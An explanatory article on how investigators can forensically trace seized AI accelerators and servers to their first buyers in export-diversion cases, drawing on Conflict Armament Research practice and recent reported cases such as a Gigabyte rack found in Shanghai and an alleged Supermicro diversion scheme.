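AI hardware is also easier to trace than missile parts in some ways. Accelerator modules and servers have serial numbers, whereas one manufacturer told CAR that it mass-produces components without them. An examiner can sometimes switch on a recovered server, but not a wrecked missile. CAR's practices of taking photographs, sending written requests with a deadline and offering to let companies correct the record would work unchanged for AI hardware.

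Its practice of withholding unique marks from some of the pictures it publishes would too. A published serial number could help someone forge a label or prompt a seller to get rid of a file.

### The rack in Shanghai

A server maker that is willing to trace a device can do so quickly. On Friday 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that it had used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in a rack at a Shanghai data centre. By Monday the rack's maker, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, had matched the numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) adds that the documents describe the rack as security for a $14 million loan.

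So far the match is between two sets of paperwork. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai is the one it shipped. A borrower could have listed serial numbers from a rack it didn't have, and someone would need to read the numbers off the hardware to rule that out. Gigabyte declined to name its customer, so outsiders can't tell whether that customer was a distributor or an end user.

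### Before anyone switches it on

An examiner should photograph a device before moving it. Cables show which switch a server was using, and nearby cartons may carry serial numbers or a recipient's name. Conflict Armament Research uses packing lists, bills of lading and cargo manifests in its weapons cases for the same reason. Close-up photographs of each label should include its edges, because lifted corners or old glue can show that someone has moved the label.

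If a server is off, it should stay off for the moment, because starting it can overwrite logs or run a program that erases the drives. The examiner removes the drives, notes which slot held each one, and copies them through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a drive but not change it. The examiner also records a hash of each copy the same day, so that anyone can check later that the data are unaltered. If the drives are encrypted, the key may be in the server's TPM and available only while the firmware stays the same, so nobody should update the firmware or discard the motherboard.

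A server that is still running is a harder case. Cutting the power erases its working memory, which may hold encryption keys, but leaving it online lets the holder wipe it remotely. A reasonable compromise is to disconnect it from the network, photograph the screen, and have a specialist copy the memory before shutting it down.

The management controller comes next, and on a DGX B300 an examiner could probably start it without the rest of the server by connecting only two of the twelve power supplies. Its event log may hold only a limited number of entries, so the examiner should save them before a full start adds new ones. Loading NVIDIA's driver also advances the GPU's counter of running time, so the examiner should keep the first reading.

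Throughout, the examiner keeps a chain of custody, a log of everyone who held the device, when they held it and what they did to it. Each removable part needs its own evidence number and sealed bag, because a server's modules are interchangeable and a court will want to know that nobody swapped one in the laboratory.

### A working eight-GPU server

Suppose that in November 2026 customs officers find a server with eight B300 GPUs in a warehouse. It is switched off but in good order, and it has a server builder's name on the front. The examination might go like this:

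1. Photograph the server and its carton. The carton and the chassis label show the same serial number.
2. Photograph the labels on the power supplies, network cards and transceivers.
3. Remove the drives and copy them. They turn out to be empty.
4. Start the management controller on an isolated network, save its logs, and read the MAC addresses and the serial numbers of the chassis, motherboard and GPUs. The asset tag is blank.
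5. Start the server from a clean drive. Record each GPU's serial number, UUID and running time, and have each GPU sign a fresh challenge.
6. Shut the server down, open it, and compare the labels on the eight modules with the numbers from the software.

The examiner can now send two requests on the same day, one to NVIDIA about the GPUs and one to the builder about the server. NVIDIA replies that it sold the eight GPUs on one baseboard to this builder in February 2026. The builder's as-built record lists the same eight serial numbers, and its sales record shows that the server went to a distributor in Singapore in April. The two companies' answers come from separate databases and are consistent. The distributor then names a cloud company in Malaysia, which received the server in May.

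The trace would take 56 days if each company used the full 28 days that CAR allows, because the first two requests run at the same time. It would identify one builder, one distributor and one cloud company, which is the first end user.

If the distributor had recorded only the number of boxes, the same trace could end with a list of every customer that bought this model in May. The transceivers or the MAC addresses might then show which of those customers had the server.

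### A dead module with its label intact

In another case, police open a parcel and find a single GPU module that no longer works. They photograph the parcel, its shipping label and both sides of the module. The examiner scans the module's barcode and types out the printed serial number as a check. A laboratory powers the board's small memory chip separately and finds the same number there.

The examiner waits until after these steps to remove the heat sink and photograph the package mark. Removing the heat sink disturbs the thermal paste or pads underneath, and their condition may show whether someone has removed it before.

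The examiner asks NVIDIA who received this serial number and whether the package mark belongs with it. If NVIDIA's production records pair the two, the package is probably still on its original board. NVIDIA then names a server builder. If the builder has an as-built record, it can identify the server that held the module and the company that bought that server. The trace can again end at one buyer, but far fewer identifiers support it.

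Without that record, the builder can only list the customers that bought servers it made in the same quarter. Dates can shorten the list. If it has 11 customers, and four of them had received their full orders before this module reached the builder on 20 March, seven remain.

The examiner should also ask whether anyone returned the module under warranty or reported it as scrapped. If NVIDIA took the module back in 2025 and sent it to a recycling firm for destruction, suspicion would fall more on the firm than on the first buyer.

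### A package with only a part number and a lot code

The hardest recovered device to trace is a bare GPU package in a plastic tray. It has a part number and a lot code, but no readable unit code.

The examiner photographs both sides next to a ruler, then photographs the top again with a lamp held low to one side, which can reveal traces of a mark that somebody has ground away. The examiner also inspects the underside closely, where thousands of tiny solder balls normally connect a GPU package to its board. Uneven balls or leftover solder suggest that someone removed the package from a board.

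A perfect set of solder balls suggests that the package was never mounted on a board, although a workshop can fit new balls. If it was never mounted, it may have left the production chain before any sale, as a reject or through theft, and there would then be no first buyer to trace.

If the package did come from a board, the maker can search its records for the package's lot. Suppose they show that 1,200 packages from that lot went onto 150 eight-GPU baseboards, and that four server builders received 60, 50, 30 and 10 of those baseboards. On this evidence alone, there is a 40% chance that the package went to the builder with 60. That percentage reflects only the size of the builder's order, so it is no reason to suspect the builder. The four builders' records might show that 30 companies bought the finished servers, and the trace would normally end with that list.

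Investigators can sometimes trace a production batch to a single buyer. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese component in a drone in Ukraine and, with the manufacturer's help, traced its batch to a Hong Kong company that had received it in 2017, according to Hayes. The papers listed a Chinese electronics firm as the end user. A batch of GPUs is less likely to go to a single company, unless perhaps that company is one of the largest cloud providers.

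Several packages from one seizure are much more useful than one, because an examiner could compare the lists of companies that each package's lot reached. CAR does something similar with the answers it gets from different manufacturers, and many of its traces have led to the same handful of large distributors. Suppose 100 companies have bought servers with this GPU and each lot reached 20 of them. An uninvolved company has a 20% chance of being on the list for any one lot, but only a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) of being on the lists for four different lots. A company on all four would deserve a closer look. Large customers appear on more lists than small ones, so a real match would be weaker evidence than in this example.

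If the silicon still works and the maker agrees to read its electronic chip ID, the examiner can trace the individual package without relying on its lot.

### How a match can mislead

A company can find a serial number in its records and still name the wrong buyer, for example because someone moved the label to another device. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes allegations that a group sent real servers to China and placed thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for inspectors to see. Before one government inspection, prosecutors say, two men used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, then attached them to the replicas and their boxes.

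The 2,107 servers in the inspection mentioned earlier were part of this case. EconoTimes reports that the compliance team of the manufacturer, Supermicro, recorded that count, and that prosecutors allege the inspectors were looking at dummy servers. One of the two men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A Supermicro co-founder charged in the same case has pleaded not guilty.

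Fake servers with real serial numbers would pass any check that relied on labels alone. But a replica with no working GPUs can't sign a challenge, so an electronic test of a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the scheme.

A forger can also put a copied number on a second working device. To detect this, the maker can check whether a device with that number has needed a repair or contacted its monitoring service since the police seized the recovered one. If so, two devices share the number, and their UUIDs or certificates should show which is genuine. Photographs can also help. A Turkish gunmaker confirmed to CAR that it had made one of two similar pistols and that the other was an unlicensed copy. CAR puts counterfeits at about 2% of the weapons it traces.

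A replacement part has a genuine number, but one linked to a different machine. In a server, comparing that number with the as-built record should reveal the swap. With a loose module, the maker has to check whether the board and the package belong together.

Clerical errors are probably more common than forgery. If a maker numbers its modules in sequence, one wrong digit can produce the serial number of another real module. An error in one of the last three digits gives one of 27 other numbers, and if the maker has used every number in that block of 1,000, all 27 belong to real modules. The maker would then confirm a match with the right model and almost the right date, but name the wrong customer. Scanning the barcode prevents most of these errors, and including a photograph in the request lets the maker check the number.

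A mistake in the seller's files is harder to catch. If a warehouse swapped two pallets, the chassis, the motherboard and all eight GPUs will lead to the same wrong customer, because they all depend on one delivery record. If 1% of delivery records name the wrong customer, reading eight serial numbers instead of one leaves the risk at 1%. But if a different seller with the same error rate supplied the transceivers, and its separate records name the same customer, the trace is wrong only if both records are wrong, which happens at most once in 10,000 cases.

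Sometimes the examiner has to rely on what the company says. For example, the maker of some drones that Islamic State had modified didn't give CAR precise sales records. A company may also employ someone with a reason to mislead. The US indictment charges both the Supermicro co-founder and the former general manager of its Taiwan office, who remains at large.

The examiner can compare the company's answer with its invoice and shipping papers, and separately ask the supposed buyer where it got the device. The examiner can also include serial numbers in the request whose buyers are already known. For example, five of the 20 numbers in a request might come from servers whose owners have already shown their invoices. If the company gets those five right, it has probably searched its records properly, though it could still lie about the other 15.

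### Did the first buyer divert the device?

In the server example, the trace led to a cloud company in Malaysia. That company may have resold the server lawfully, lost it to theft, or been deceived by a customer who promised to keep it in the country. Someone else may have ordered it in the company's name, or a carrier may have sent it elsewhere before delivery. The company may also have been a front from the start. The serial numbers would be the same in all of these cases, so the trace can't show which one happened. ATF treats the name at the end of a firearms trace as an investigative lead for the same reason.

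Small Arms Survey (2009) describes finding where a legal weapon entered the illicit market as the ultimate but "often elusive" goal of tracing. By 2018, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) had identified that point in 1,072 of the 11,093 diversion cases in its database, or just under 10% (*Diversion Digest Issue 01*, 2018). CAR's work on electronic parts suggests that diversion typically happens after the manufacturer's sale, often at a distributor. In the Shanghai case, Gigabyte knows who its customer was but says it doesn't know how the rack got to the city.

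A buyer can also divert some of its hardware and keep the rest. In another case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. If one buyer had ordered all 130, an inspector could still have found dozens of them where they should be.

To find out who diverted a device, investigators must establish who had it after the first sale. Suppose the Malaysian company's switches logged the recovered server's MAC addresses until 14 August 2026, and a freight company's packing list shows the chassis serial number leaving a port on 2 September. The server left the building, and perhaps changed hands, within those 19 days, so investigators can ask who had access to it, who signed for the crate and who paid the freight. If the switches never logged those addresses, the server may never have reached the company, and investigators would question the distributor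 and the carrier.
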